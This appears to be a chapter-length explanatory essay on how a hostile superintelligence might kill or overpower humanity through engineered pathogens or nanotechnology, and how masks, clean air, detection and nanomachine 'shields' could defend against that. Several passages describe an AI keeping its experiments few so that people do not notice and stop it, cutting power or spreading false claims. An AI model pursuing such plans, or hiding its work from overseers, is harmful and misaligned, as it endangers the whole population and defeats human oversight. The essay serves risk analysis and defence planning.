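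*The Four Pillars* (2025), a defence plan from the biosecurity team at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, combines protective equipment, clean buildings, early detection and rapid medicines. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed the team's head, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, reports that the team thinks the plan could cut the worst biological risks by at least half. The plan aims to detect any new agent a month before most of the world has caught it. If infections double every three days, they grow about a thousandfold in 30 days, so the agent would have to be detected when about 0.1% of people, or eight million, have been infected.

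The worst case for detection is a pathogen that spreads without causing symptoms and kills later. HIV spread for decades before doctors discovered it, because serious symptoms usually take eight to ten years to appear. Sequencing could reveal an airborne pathogen of this kind before anyone fell ill. Governments would then have to close schools and hand out respirators based on laboratory results alone.

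According to the plan, detection will probably favour defenders in the long run, because an AI good enough to disguise a pathogen should also be good enough to see through the disguise. This is doubtful if the attacker has the better AI. A stronger reason for optimism is that defenders don't need to understand an unfamiliar genetic sequence to find it suspicious. If the amount of it in the sewage of several cities doubles every few days, they can tell that something is spreading.

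### Respirators

A respirator filters the air its wearer breathes in. Its protection factor is the number by which it divides the particles that reach the wearer, so a factor of 100 means that one particle in a hundred gets through. *The Four Pillars* gives these estimates:

| Type | Protection factor | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | below 10 | $0.05–0.10 |
| Disposable N95 | 10–100 | $0.50–1 |
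| Reusable rubber half-mask | 100–1,000 or more | $20–80 |
| Powered respirator with a fan | about 10,000 | $600–2,500 |

The plan favours the reusable half-mask, which can last six months on one set of filters and more than ten years in storage. If the mask also filters exhaled air, the combined protection factor between two wearers is 100 × 100, or 10,000.

People have to keep their masks on, however. Someone who wears a factor-100 mask for 95% of the time they spend near others still breathes in about 6% of the particles they would without a mask (5% while it is off and 1% while it is on), so their real protection factor is about 17. Wearing a factor-10,000 device just as often only raises this to 20.

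Even a 17-fold reduction in dose could stop an epidemic. In a population without immunity, a person with measles infects about 15 others. If the risk of infection falls in proportion to the dose, dividing everyone's dose by 17 lowers that number to about 0.9, and an outbreak dies out when each case causes fewer than one more. A mask worn most of the time can therefore protect a population well while leaving each wearer at some risk.

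Not everyone would need a mask. The plan cites estimates that between 12 and 45 million people would have to leave home to keep American power, water and hospitals running. Forty million masks at $50 each would cost $2 billion. The plan says 30 million masks could cost less than $500 million, or under $17 each, which is below the lowest price in its table. That may be possible, since some overseas manufacturers claim to make them for less than $5. Someone would need to check that the cheap masks fit and filter properly.

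### Clean air indoors

People can't eat or sleep in a respirator, so they also need rooms with safe air. Ventilation and filters remove particles. Far-ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of around 222 nanometres, damages microbes in the air but barely penetrates the dead outer layer of human skin, so the lamps can stay on while people are in the room.

Suppose ventilation replaces the air in a room v times an hour, and filters or lamps clean it as well as c further replacements would. With a steady source of germs in the room, the amount left in the air falls to

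v ÷ (v + c)

of what it was. If v is 3 and a portable filter adds 6, a third of the germs remain. In 2022 a team led by Ewan Eadie ran five far-ultraviolet lamps in a room-sized chamber with three air changes an hour. The lamps reduced live airborne bacteria by 98.4%, which matches the formula for about 184 extra air changes.

That figure is impressive, but it comes from a chamber, and the lamps may work less well in an office. The formula assumes that the air mixes evenly, so it doesn't account for the added risk to someone sitting in front of a person who coughs. The lamps also produce some ozone, and they don't protect people from catching diseases elsewhere.

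Few buildings have far-ultraviolet lamps, so the plan also includes emergency measures. One is triethylene glycol, a chemical that seems to kill germs as a vapour and to be safe to breathe. The United States makes enough of it to treat all its industrial buildings continuously, though the plan calls for more studies first. Another is to teach households to build filters from insulation and furnace fans, an idea the authors call speculative.

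### Vaccines and drugs

Scientists had a design for a Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome. Testing it and making enough to begin mass vaccination took about another eleven months.

Even 100 days could be too long to wait for a vaccine. If infections doubled every three days, that would be enough time for 33 doublings, which would take the number infected from one person to more than eight billion. Real epidemics slow down as people stay at home and fewer are left to infect, but the calculation shows why people need the other layers of defence to hold the disease back while scientists develop a vaccine.

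AI can speed up some of the work of developing medicines. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* reports that researchers have already designed proteins that bind to influenza and to the virus that causes Covid-19. Such proteins might become treatments, but medicines designed with AI still need trials and factories. An attacker can also choose or engineer a disease that resists known medicines. Without using AI, the Soviet weapons programme produced a strain of plague that resisted more than 15 kinds of antibiotics.

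### Mirror bacteria

The hardest case for all these defences is a mirror bacterium, which nobody can make yet. Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but living things use almost entirely one form of each. The *Mirror Bacteria Report* (2024) explains that all of these molecules would be reversed in a mirror bacterium.

In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could endanger people, animals and plants. Some of them had spent years working towards mirror life. Two of the scientists say in Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* that someone could build a mirror bacterium within 10 to 30 years. A superintelligence might shorten that time.

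JCVI explains that immune systems recognise bacteria by the shapes of their molecules and might fail to recognise the reversed shapes of mirror bacteria. Many antibiotics fit onto a particular bacterial molecule, so they might not fit its mirror image. Vaccines rely on the immune system to break up foreign proteins, and the body's enzymes can't easily cut mirror ones. Standard sequencing also uses natural enzymes, so it might not read mirror DNA, and defenders would need other methods, such as electron microscopes. Chemists could make mirror versions of some antibiotics, but they couldn't treat every forest and field with them.

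McCarty and Moorhouse stress in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* that much of this is uncertain. For example, mirror bacteria might struggle to feed because many natural nutrients would have the wrong handedness for them. According to AAI (2025), the scientists behind the warning still want researchers to pause this work and funders to stop supporting it. Little would be lost by a pause while few people want mirror bacteria, and it would deprive a malicious AI of research to build on, though the AI itself could ignore the pause.

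Filters still work, because they stop particles whatever form the molecules take. But mirror bacteria could live in soil and dust, so people might catch them from the environment rather than from an infected person whose mask could block them at the source. *The Four Pillars* therefore expresses less confidence that a protection factor of 100 would be enough outdoors. People would need better masks and rooms sealed against the outside air. If the bacteria attacked crops, people would also need another source of food.

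### Does the attacker or the defender have the advantage?

Foresight Institute describes a trend it calls "small kills all", in which cheaper technology lets fewer and fewer people do more and more damage. Snyder-Beattie's team doesn't deny that engineered agents are becoming easier to make, but argues that any agent still has to enter the body, that the lungs are the hardest entry route to protect, and that masks and filters protect them against all agents at once. Both can be right, because an attacker might have millions of possible agents to choose from, none of which can get through a good filter.

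The argument for barriers is convincing for a disease that spreads from person to person through the air, but weaker for agents that persist in the environment or attack crops. Unlike a virus, an AI could also cut the electricity that runs the fans, or flood the internet with false claims that the masks are poisonous. Barriers protect people only temporarily, so those behind them need a vaccine or some other way to come out safely before their supplies fail.

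For now, attackers benefit because so little of the defence exists. When the plan came out in October 2025, sequencing for unknown agents was at the pilot stage, and the stockpile of masks was a goal for the end of 2027. Finland and Switzerland have shelters that could protect their citizens from biological attack, but these have room for about 0.2% of the world's population. The White House proposed cutting the 2026 budget of BARDA, the American agency that develops emergency vaccines and drugs, by $361 million, or more than a third.

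## Could an AI build nanotechnology weapons?

Nobody has shown whether an AI could build nanotechnology weapons. Living cells contain molecular machines that build things and copy themselves, so some kinds of nanomachine are clearly possible. People disagree about whether humans or AIs could build much tougher and more versatile ones from materials such as diamond, and how long that would take.

Molecular nanotechnology could let a rogue AI make what it needs from common materials instead of depending on human industry. It might also produce weapons faster than any human arms industry.

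### What Drexler proposed

In *Engines Of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler contrasted ordinary manufacturing, which handles atoms in bulk by melting, cutting, etching or mixing them, with molecular nanotechnology, which would put each molecule in a chosen place. The book's central machine is the assembler, a box with a robot arm about a hundred atoms long. Conveyors bring molecules to the arm, which adds them to an unfinished object in the order given on an instruction tape.

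One assembler can't make anything large. Even if it placed a million atoms a second, it would need more than a trillion years to make a kilogram of diamond. Drexler proposed that assemblers build more assemblers, which makes them replicators.

He allowed a billion atoms for a complete replicator, including its arms, tape reader, chemical processors and a simple computer. At a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If only the first machine made copies, there would be 36 of them after ten hours. If every copy also copies itself, the population doubles 36 times in those ten hours:

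2^36 = 68,719,476,736,

or about 69 billion machines. Together they would weigh only about a milligram, but after another eight hours they would weigh a tonne. On paper they would outweigh the Earth within two days, though Drexler pointed out that they would run out of ingredients long before that.

Whether the copies can copy themselves matters more than how fast each copy is made. If each machine took a day to make one copy, a single machine would multiply into a tonne of machines in a little over two months, given enough material and energy.

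### Grey goo and ordinary weapons

Drexler warned in a 1986 book that replicators tougher than bacteria could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days. Runaway replicators that consume living matter to copy themselves became known as "grey goo". The book also describes a less exotic danger, that a government with assemblers could rapidly build improved versions of existing weapons in huge numbers, or release programmable "germs" against its enemies.

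Drexler later came to think other weapons were the more likely danger. When Open Philanthropy interviewed him for a review of the subject in about 2015, he said that grey goo could not arise by accident, because someone would have to design it. He and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, still think runaway replicators are physically possible, but they expect other dangers from the technology to come first. Open Philanthropy suggests these could include new kinds of drones and easily made centrifuges for enriching uranium.

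A replicator about the size of a bacterium, loose in a forest, would have to find food, break it down, power itself and carry its own instructions. A machine in a factory can get purified ingredients, electricity and instructions from outside, and the weapons it makes don't have to copy themselves. Freitas and Merkle argue in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that medical nanomachines would be simpler and smaller if they didn't replicate, and the same should be true of weapons. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* reports that Drexler himself had decided by 2004 that molecular nanotechnology didn't need self-replicating machines.

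The factories could still multiply. In his more technical 1992 book, *Nanosystems*, Drexler calculated that a molecular production system could double its own capacity in less than 10,000 seconds, or about three hours. Twenty doublings would turn one factory into a million in just over two days, if they had enough raw materials and power. An AI with such factories could outproduce its enemies without releasing a replicator.

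An AI that wanted to rule the world would have little use for grey goo, which might destroy things it wanted to keep. Someone who wanted to kill everyone might want grey goo, but would have to solve a harder design problem than an arms manufacturer would.

### Yudkowsky's route from proteins to nanomachines

Drexler expected people to reach molecular nanotechnology in stages, starting with proteins. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, imagined a superintelligence going through similar stages very quickly. His argument needs five premises:

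1. The AI can work out which proteins will fold into the parts it wants.
2. It can order them from laboratories over the internet and get someone to mix them together.
3. The proteins join up into a crude machine that responds to instructions sent as sound.
4. That machine can build a better one, which builds a better one still, until the AI has general-purpose replicators.
5. The AI needs so few experiments that people don't notice and stop it.

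Yudkowsky suggested the whole process might take about a week once the AI could predict how proteins fold. He acknowledged that he was making the scenario up, and thought a superintelligence might find a better plan. In a later version, quoted in the essay *grey goo is unlikely*, the final product is "diamondoid bacteria". These would run on sunlight, build themselves from the elements in air, spread around the world, enter people's blood and strike on a timer.

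Ordering the DNA is the most plausible step. Screening might not catch the order, because parts for a new kind of machine might not resemble any known pathogen or toxin.

All five premises have to hold for this plan to work. For example, if each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the plan has a 33% chance of working. At 50% each, the chance is 3%. But a superintelligence could try several plans, so its overall chance of success could be higher.

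Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a more recent version of the case in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, which accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think a superintelligence could probably develop something at least as powerful as nanotechnology, but they say the book's argument doesn't depend on this, because a superintelligence would defeat humanity even if no such technology existed. That is a fair description of their argument, but if the most detailed example of how an AI might win turned out to be infeasible, it would be reasonable to become a little less sure that it would win.

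### The Smalley-Drexler debate

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel prize for discovering the carbon molecule buckminsterfullerene, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers were impossible, for two reasons. First, the atoms around a reaction affect how it goes, so an assembler would need several "fingers" to control many atoms at once. These would have to work in a space about a nanometre across, and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit. Second, the fingers would be sticky, since an atom might stay bonded to the finger that had carried it.

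Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins molecules in a specified order without gripping each atom. An assembler could likewise hold a reactive molecule in the right position and let ordinary chemistry make the bond.

In 2003 *Chemical & Engineering News* published a further exchange between Smalley and Drexler. Smalley wrote that controlling a reaction this way would take "something very much like an enzyme", a protein that speeds up reactions in cells. He argued that enzymes work in water, and asked how a machine that relied on them could make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that his factories would be dry and would use mechanical guidance instead of enzymes.

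None of the specialists Open Philanthropy interviewed said that the exchange between Drexler and Smalley had settled the matter. Smalley's point about fat fingers seems weak against the design Drexler actually proposed, because ribosomes assemble molecules without fingers. Stickiness is a more serious problem, and later attempts to work with diamond ran into it.

### An attempt to build with diamond

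In the early 2000s, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration to develop a working nanofactory. According to the group's *What is a Nanofactory?*, the machine might fit on a desktop and make large diamond-like products from simple ingredients such as natural gas. The group hoped to have nanofactories on sale by 2030.

In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal (2023), a pseudonymous physicist who simulates nanoscale materials, investigated what became of the project. One of the project's papers simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The carbon was supposed to stay on the surface when the tool pulled away, but it came away with the tool four times out of five when the tip contained germanium and every time when it contained silicon. A later simulation by the collaboration found that the germanium tool worked every time, which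 titotal finds surprising. The simulations also showed that two tools could fuse if they touched, so a factory would have to keep them apart.

The collaboration's only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. Only one research group had ever imaged the atoms on the relevant diamond surface, and without a reliable image the experimenters couldn't tell whether they had put anything in the right place. They moved to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch. As far as titotal could find, the collaboration never placed a single carbon atom on diamond.

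This was a small, underfunded project working mostly with one material, so its failure is weak evidence about what is physically possible. It does illustrate the limits of planning by theory alone. Researchers had spent years calculating how best to place the carbon, and the experiments then stopped because nobody could see the surface well enough. A superintelligence might have foreseen that problem, but only if it knew things about laboratory work that the theorists apparently didn't.

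### How much could an AI work out without experiments?

The laws that govern chemistry are well known, but the equations are too hard to solve exactly for anything except very small systems. Chemists use approximations, but even these take a lot of computation for large systems. In the ordinary form of the most popular method, density functional theory, the computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms. If a computer takes an hour to simulate 200 atoms, it would take about 14,000 years to simulate the 100,000 or more atoms in a ribosome.

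An AI could avoid much of this difficulty. Drexler noted in 1986 that predicting how a natural protein folds is a different task from designing one that folds predictably, because a designer can avoid the cases that are hard to calculate. *Nanosystems* takes the same approach to machinery. Drexler designed computers with sliding diamond rods because they were easier to analyse than electronic ones, not because he thought they were the best possible.

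AI has also made approximate simulation much faster. In May 2025, Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released more than 100 million density functional calculations for training AI models, which can then produce similar results around 10,000 times faster. But these models reproduce the errors in their training data, and they are less reliable for molecules unlike those in the data. An AI designing a completely new kind of machine would often need to simulate such unfamiliar molecules.

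It would therefore need to do at least some experiments, and the number would greatly affect how long the work took. Suppose a project needs 200 rounds of testing, each depending on the results of the last. At one round a week it takes nearly four years, and at one a day it takes less than seven months. Thinking faster helps only if it reduces the number of rounds, because it doesn't shorten the time a protein takes to grow or a parcel takes to arrive.

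More rounds also make the project harder to keep secret. If each round carries a 1% chance that someone discovers and stops the project, an AI that needs 200 rounds has a 13% chance of finishing, while one that needs five has a 95% chance. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a short testing phase because they think this kind of engineering can be solved mainly by thinking. They describe this as their best guess.

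titotal expects much slower progress. People have to order parts, prepare samples and maintain equipment, and then work out why the last experiment failed, which might be because a colleague contaminated the samples. Robots could take over some of this, but someone has to build the robotic laboratory first. titotal guesses that at the 2023 pace of research, Drexler-style nanotechnology is at least 60 years away, if it is possible at all. That guess says little about a superintelligence, since titotal's analysis focuses on the next decade or so and assumes that AI doesn't rapidly improve itself. titotal does briefly consider a more advanced AI, and thinks people would have a very good chance of catching it if they were looking.

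### Soft machines and hard machines

Yudkowsky and Soares cite living things as proof that nanomachines can be powerful. Algae are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre across, and some double their numbers in less than a day. Their ribosomes can build almost any protein from the right instructions. Proteins can produce other materials, including bone and wood, so proteins might also be able to build a tiny arm that positions atoms. Evolution would be unlikely to produce such an arm, because a partial one gives an organism no advantage.

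Biology also uses weak materials. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that the forces holding most proteins in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond. They expect engineers to improve greatly on cells, much as aircraft fly faster than birds and carry far heavier loads.

The article in Physics World draws the opposite lesson from biology. At a nanomachine's scale, water behaves like thick syrup, surfaces stick to each other, and moving molecules constantly batter every part. Cells exploit these conditions. Their soft parts change shape, and the battering brings molecules together so they can stick in the right places. Rigid gears and bearings would shake and might seize up. The article acknowledges that Drexler's machines break no physical law, but it calls his approach the least likely to deliver results. It also predicts that grey goo would be very hard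 to make, because evolution has had billions of years to adapt life to these conditions.

Some of Drexler's proposed factories would avoid the problem of water by working in a dry, sealed space, but grey goo would have to survive outdoors. The comparison with aircraft doesn't help much there either, because aircraft can't feed themselves or reproduce. Grey goo would have to be better than bacteria at living on whatever it finds, and no machine yet built comes close to them at this.

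Even if both soft and hard machines are possible, soft machines may not be able to build hard ones. Richard Jones, a physicist whom Open Philanthropy interviewed, was sceptical that protein-like machines could develop hard ones. titotal asks how a biological robot would stop two diamond tools from sticking together, and whether a floppy protein arm would hold a tool any better than a computer-controlled microscope does. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that proteins can direct the making of harder materials. This is true of bone, but bone grows as a material with a rough structure, not as a precise machine. This step has the least evidence of any premise in Yudkowsky's scenario.

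An AI might not need nanotechnology to kill people. It could use a heavily engineered microbe made from ordinary biological parts, or possibly a mirror bacterium. The danger would then be an engineered disease, and there is far less doubt that this is physically possible than there is for nanotechnology weapons.

### What expert reviews concluded

Open Philanthropy found no scientific consensus on whether atomically precise manufacturing is feasible even in principle. One report it reviewed, by the US National Academy of Sciences, identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing would be, and recommended funding experiments. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible. But its report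 covered the subject in only two pages, which seem to be about Drexler's earlier idea of free-moving assemblers.

The specialists Open Philanthropy interviewed generally thought some form of the technology was plausible. Drexler and Phoenix suggested that a dangerous version might be possible within a decade if researchers agreed on a route and were well funded, but the others expected it to take longer. Most of the uncertainty was about which abilities could be combined. For example, a machine that places atoms precisely but slowly, or works with only a few materials, would be of little use to an invading AI, even though it would be valuable to scientists.

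The specialists also thought a dangerous advance would be very unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely, unless it came from a secret project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. This is somewhat reassuring for defenders while people are doing the research. But an AI working alone wouldn't publish papers or attend conferences, so the main signs might be unusual orders for chemicals and equipment.

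### What AI had changed by 2026

Yudkowsky's first premise looks much stronger than it did in 2008. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting the shapes of single proteins in 2020, and researchers now use AI to design new ones. In 2025, a team led by David Baker at the University of Washington reported designing working enzymes from scratch for a multi-step reaction. These enzymes cut chemical bonds in a liquid and are not parts of an assembler. A ribosome, by comparison, combines more than fifty separate molecules.

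Nanomachines didn't follow within a week of AlphaFold, which shows that predicting how proteins fold was a smaller part of the problem than Yudkowsky's scenario might suggest. This doesn't refute him, because his scenario involves a superintelligence, not a program that only predicts protein shapes.

AI has also designed complete genomes. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using AI to write new genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. The natural virus they started from has only about 5,400 letters in its genome, compared with several million for a typical bacterium. The virus also needs its host's ribosomes to reproduce, so these designs were still far from an artificial organism that can live by itself.

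Laboratory work is getting faster too. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory, where it tested about 36,000 mixtures for making a protein without living cells. Over several rounds, GPT-5 chose new mixtures based on earlier results and cut the cost of producing the protein by 40%. People still prepared and loaded the materials. For tasks that robots can already do, such as mixing liquids, this weakens titotal's argument about slow human work. It is less relevant to examining single atoms on a diamond surface.

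Progress on placing atoms has been much slower. In 2025, researchers reported using specially designed molecules to pull single hydrogen atoms off the tip of a scanning microscope, repeatedly and under mechanical control. This is an advance on what titotal described, because Freitas and Merkle's plan needed a tool that removes hydrogen. But removing an atom from a tip is one small operation, and a self-copying machine would have to perform around a billion operations correctly without a room full of equipment.

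### Built and unbuilt machines

People can already move individual atoms and make molecular machines for particular jobs. In about 1990, IBM researchers used a microscope to spell out the company's initials in xenon atoms, and researchers have since positioned silicon atoms by mechanical force alone. Chemists have made a molecular arm, driven by changes in acidity, that picks up a molecule and puts it down elsewhere. They have also made molecular cars that move across a surface at up to 300 nanometres an hour, or less than 3 millimetres a year. Other researchers have folded DNA into a device that targeted tumours in mice.

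People still disagree about whether anyone can combine such abilities in a hard, fast, general-purpose factory, whether protein machines could help to build it, and how many experiments a superintelligence would need. Nobody has publicly demonstrated such a factory, or an artificial non-biological replicator that can feed and copy itself in the wild. Repeated doubling can't begin until the first machine that can copy itself has been built.

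## Could a defence against hostile nanomachines work?

A defence might work against nanomachines that eat living things to copy themselves, provided people had built it before the attack. Such machines would give off a lot of heat, which defenders could look for. Factory-made weapons that never copy themselves would be much harder to notice. Nobody has built a dangerous nanomachine or a defence against one, so the evidence is almost entirely calculations.

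### Why replicators would give off heat

The most detailed calculation is in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000). Ecophagy means eating the environment. The paper examines how quickly replicators could turn the biosphere (everything alive on Earth's surface) into copies of themselves. Living things would be better raw material than rock because they contain far more carbon for building diamond-like parts, and also the energy to build them.

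He put the mass of the biosphere at 5 × 10^15 kg. The smallest replicator he thought plausible had about 70 million atoms and copied itself in about 100 seconds. If nothing slowed its descendants down, they would consume the biosphere in about two hours.

Distance wouldn't slow hostile nanomachines much. If they drifted on the wind from a single starting point, they would take about a month to cover the planet, but an attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced places could cut that to 40 minutes. The scarcity of sulphur in living things and rock might matter more, because it could make the machines copy themselves up to 41 times more slowly, at least for the designs Freitas considered.

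Heat is a more serious limit. Freitas used Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of machinery by straightforward methods would release about 100 million joules (100 MJ), roughly the energy in three litres of petrol. At that rate, converting the biosphere would release 5 × 10^23 joules. The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, and radiates more as it warms up. If the replicators are to keep the average temperature from rising above T (in kelvin), their last doubling has to take at least

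t = E ÷ (2.8 × 10^7 × T^4 − 1.75 × 10^17)

seconds. Here E is the heat released, the first term in the brackets is the power the Earth radiates, and the second is the power it receives from the Sun. In this simple model the Earth's normal temperature is 281 kelvin, or about 8°C. Freitas worked out the time for different amounts of warming and different amounts of heat per kilogram:

| Average warming | 100 MJ per kg | 10 MJ per kg | 0.1 MJ per kg |
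|---|---|---|---|
| 4°C | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 19°C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 92°C, when water boils | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Freitas thought 100 MJ was the most likely figure for machines that had to digest every kind of living thing. He also thought climate scientists would notice 4°C of warming almost immediately. An attack slow enough to stay near that threshold would therefore take about 20 months, and a faster one would be hotter and easier to detect. He concluded that watchful defenders would have plenty of time.

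Most of that time comes at the end. In the 19°C case, machines that copy themselves every 100 seconds could multiply freely until they weighed 50 million tonnes, only 0.001% of the biosphere. Starting from one machine, they would reach that mass in less than three hours, but the last 17 doublings would take about seven months.

These figures are rough. Freitas counted 100 MJ for every kilogram of living matter, although he expected the finished machines to weigh only about a quarter as much. Counting only the finished machines would cut the 20 months to about five. But he also assumed that the Earth sheds heat very efficiently, and under a more realistic assumption the last doubling would take about 40% longer.

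Freitas recommended an immediate international moratorium on building replicators that can forage for themselves, with exceptions for biological research and computer simulations. He wanted satellites to scan the Earth's whole surface in infrared for unexplained hot spots. He also called for a long research programme on countermeasures, and eventually for direct sampling of land, sea and air.

### Faster attacks and thinly spread ones

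The programmer Hal Finney replied within weeks in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000). He praised the numbers but found the conclusions much too comforting. He pointed out that the 20-month figure applies only if the attacker wants to finish before anyone notices, which is absurd because people would notice the destruction of New York whatever happened to the average temperature.

Finney also objected to the figure of 100 MJ. Freitas himself wrote that plants release only about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they take in, so he was assuming that advanced machines would be less efficient than plants. At 10 MJ, the seven months would fall to about three weeks. Drexler thought that 0.1 MJ might be possible in theory, though Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it. Inefficient machines would presumably be easier to build, so 100 MJ may be a fair guess for the first ones that people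 make. It is a much less safe assumption for machines designed by a superintelligence, which might be a far better engineer.

An attacker could also avoid early detection by spreading the machines before they multiply. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil described a two-stage attack. The machines first spread around the world over several weeks, using only about one part in 10^15 of the carbon in living things. Then they start copying themselves at the same time. Fifty doublings, at 100 seconds each, would multiply their number by about 10^15 in less than 90 minutes.

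During the first stage there would be only a few kilograms of machines worldwide. Making them would release about as much heat as burning a bucketful of petrol, which no satellite would pick out. The heat limit would still apply in the second stage. If building each kilogram released 100 MJ, the machines would reach 50 million tonnes in about an hour and would then have to slow down to avoid overheating the biomass they feed on. They therefore couldn't consume the whole biosphere in 90 minutes, but the defenders might get less than an hour's warning.

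An AI that wanted to kill people wouldn't need to eat the biosphere. Freitas also modelled machines that kill a person by drilling through tissue. Killing someone in one second would take about 42 grams of machines, or 0.06% of the body's mass. The mass needed is inversely proportional to the square root of the time allowed, so 0.7 grams would be enough to kill someone in an hour. At that dose, enough machines for eight billion people would weigh about 5,600 tonnes. Making them at 100 MJ per kilogram would release about as much heat as the world's energy use does in half a minute. Machines that carried a poison could be much lighter.

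Despite these objections, Freitas is right that anyone who turns a large part of the biosphere into machinery has to get rid of a lot of heat, unless the machinery is extraordinarily efficient. His claim that defenders would have ample warning holds for inefficient machines that start in a few places and try to consume everything, but not as a general rule.

### Dust, rock and the sea floor

Freitas considered replicators that would multiply away from living things before threatening them. The slowest would live on bare rock and run on sunlight. Even in ideal conditions they would need about 2.6 years to match the mass of the biosphere, and people sampling the soil should find them long before that. Machines on the sea floor could feed on methane and dissolved carbon dioxide, but they would warm the water around them. He estimated that defenders with thermometers all over the seabed could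 detect these machines once they together weighed about 20,000 tonnes.

Airborne replicators are more worrying. They would take carbon from the air and energy from the Sun, and they could multiply until they blocked out daylight. In Freitas's example, they copy themselves in about 46 minutes. Less than two days after a single machine gets loose, they dim the Sun by 1%, which he thought instruments could detect. Total darkness follows about three and a half hours later. Better dust monitors, if they could detect a hundred-millionth of the replicators' final mass, would lengthen the warning to about 14 hours.

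He proposed a fleet of tiny robots carrying nets with holes less than half a thousandth of a millimetre wide. Aircraft or rockets would release 88 kg of them over each of a million places, roughly one for every town. The robots would sink through the atmosphere and filter it in about 24 hours. The dust would darken the sky before they finished, but it would stop multiplying exponentially once it blocked its own sunlight, so the robots could still catch up. People could survive a few dark days, so this might work if 88,000 tonnes of robots were already ready for release.

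### How an active shield would work

The net-carrying robots are an example of an active shield, a standing defence of sensors and small machines that finds and destroys hostile replicators. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, trace the idea to Drexler's 1986 book. They think defending against a nanomachine attack is much more achievable than preventing anyone from launching one.

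A shield could look for replicators at several scales. Satellites would watch for heat, and sampling stations would search air, soil and seawater for particles that are neither ordinary dust nor living cells. At the smallest scale, machines could patrol inside living things, much as white blood cells do. If they found a replicator, they could break it, disable it or seal it in a bag.

Factories could make the patrolling machines in advance, so the machines wouldn't have to copy themselves, which might let them multiply out of control. Freitas thought this preparation was one of three advantages defenders would have while an enemy was still multiplying. The others were that defensive machines could concentrate on fighting, while the enemy's replicators would also have to grow and hide, and that breaking a complicated machine takes less effort than building one. Once the enemy stopped copying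 and started killing, he thought only the advantage of preparation would still fully apply.

Defenders can hold a population of replicators steady if

mass of defenders ≥ (time to find and destroy one replicator ÷ time for it to copy itself) × mass of replicators.

For example, if the replicators copy themselves every 1,000 seconds and a defensive machine needs 10 seconds to deal with one, the defenders need only 1% of the replicators' mass. If a defensive machine needs 1,000 seconds, mostly for searching, the defenders need as much mass as the replicators. Replicators that hide well are therefore dangerous even if they are easy to destroy.

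Freitas also estimated what it would take to protect all plants, animals and fungi. Visiting each of their 3 × 10^26 cells once a year for 100 seconds would take 10^21 machines. The machines would fit in half an Olympic swimming pool and use about 10 gigawatts, the output of ten large nuclear reactors.

Finney objected most strongly to this plan, which requires machines that can enter every such cell on Earth, recognise intruders and destroy them without hurting the host. Such machines would be among the most sophisticated nanotechnology imaginable, whereas Freitas's attackers can't match the efficiency of a green plant. Finney argued that a society that could build the shield would have been able to build grey goo long before, so the goo could arrive first. He also thought Freitas treated detection as the hard part and defence as relatively easy, when most people who had studied the problem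 believed the opposite.

### A warning-time example

The following figures are an illustration. Suppose that an attacker releases one replicator weighing 10^-15 kg, about as much as a bacterium, and that the population doubles every 1,000 seconds. It takes about 50 doublings, or 14 hours, to reach 1 kg. Another 50 or so take it from 1 kg to the mass of the biosphere. Leaving out the heat limit for now, the defenders' remaining time depends on when they notice:

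| Mass of replicators when defenders notice | Doublings left | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gram | 62 | 17 hours |
| 1 kg | 52 | 14 hours |
| 1 tonne | 42 | 12 hours |
| 1 million tonnes | 22 | 6 hours |

Finding 1 kg of the machines somewhere on Earth would be a remarkable feat, and it would leave the defenders 14 hours to respond. Sensors a thousand times more sensitive would add less than three hours. The defenders couldn't design a countermeasure, manufacture it and send it round the world in that time, so the shield has to be in place beforehand.

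Heat would slow the last stage of the attack. If the machines release 100 MJ of heat per kilogram and stay within the 19°C limit, they have to slow down about 11 hours after reaching 1 kg, and the rest of the attack takes months. But by the time they slow down, their total mass is about 500 million tonnes and the Earth is heating up fast, so defeating them would be far easier in the first 11 hours.

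Slower copying helps defenders much more than better sensors do. If the machines took a day to double, defenders would have about seven weeks after finding the first kilogram. It may be reasonable to expect that doubling time from early machines that have to gather materials outdoors that are hard to work with.

### Plans for a shield

Several groups have developed Drexler's idea. The Lifeboat Foundation, a charity concerned with threats to human survival, has a programme called NanoShield. The foundation's *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008) says the fund would not pay for orbiting lasers or curtains of "utility fog" (swarms of tiny linked robots) in the near future. The fund's first goal was to pay for another study by Freitas, who had found preliminary evidence that building with diamond might be too unreliable at ordinary outdoor temperatures for microscopic replicators to threaten human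 survival.

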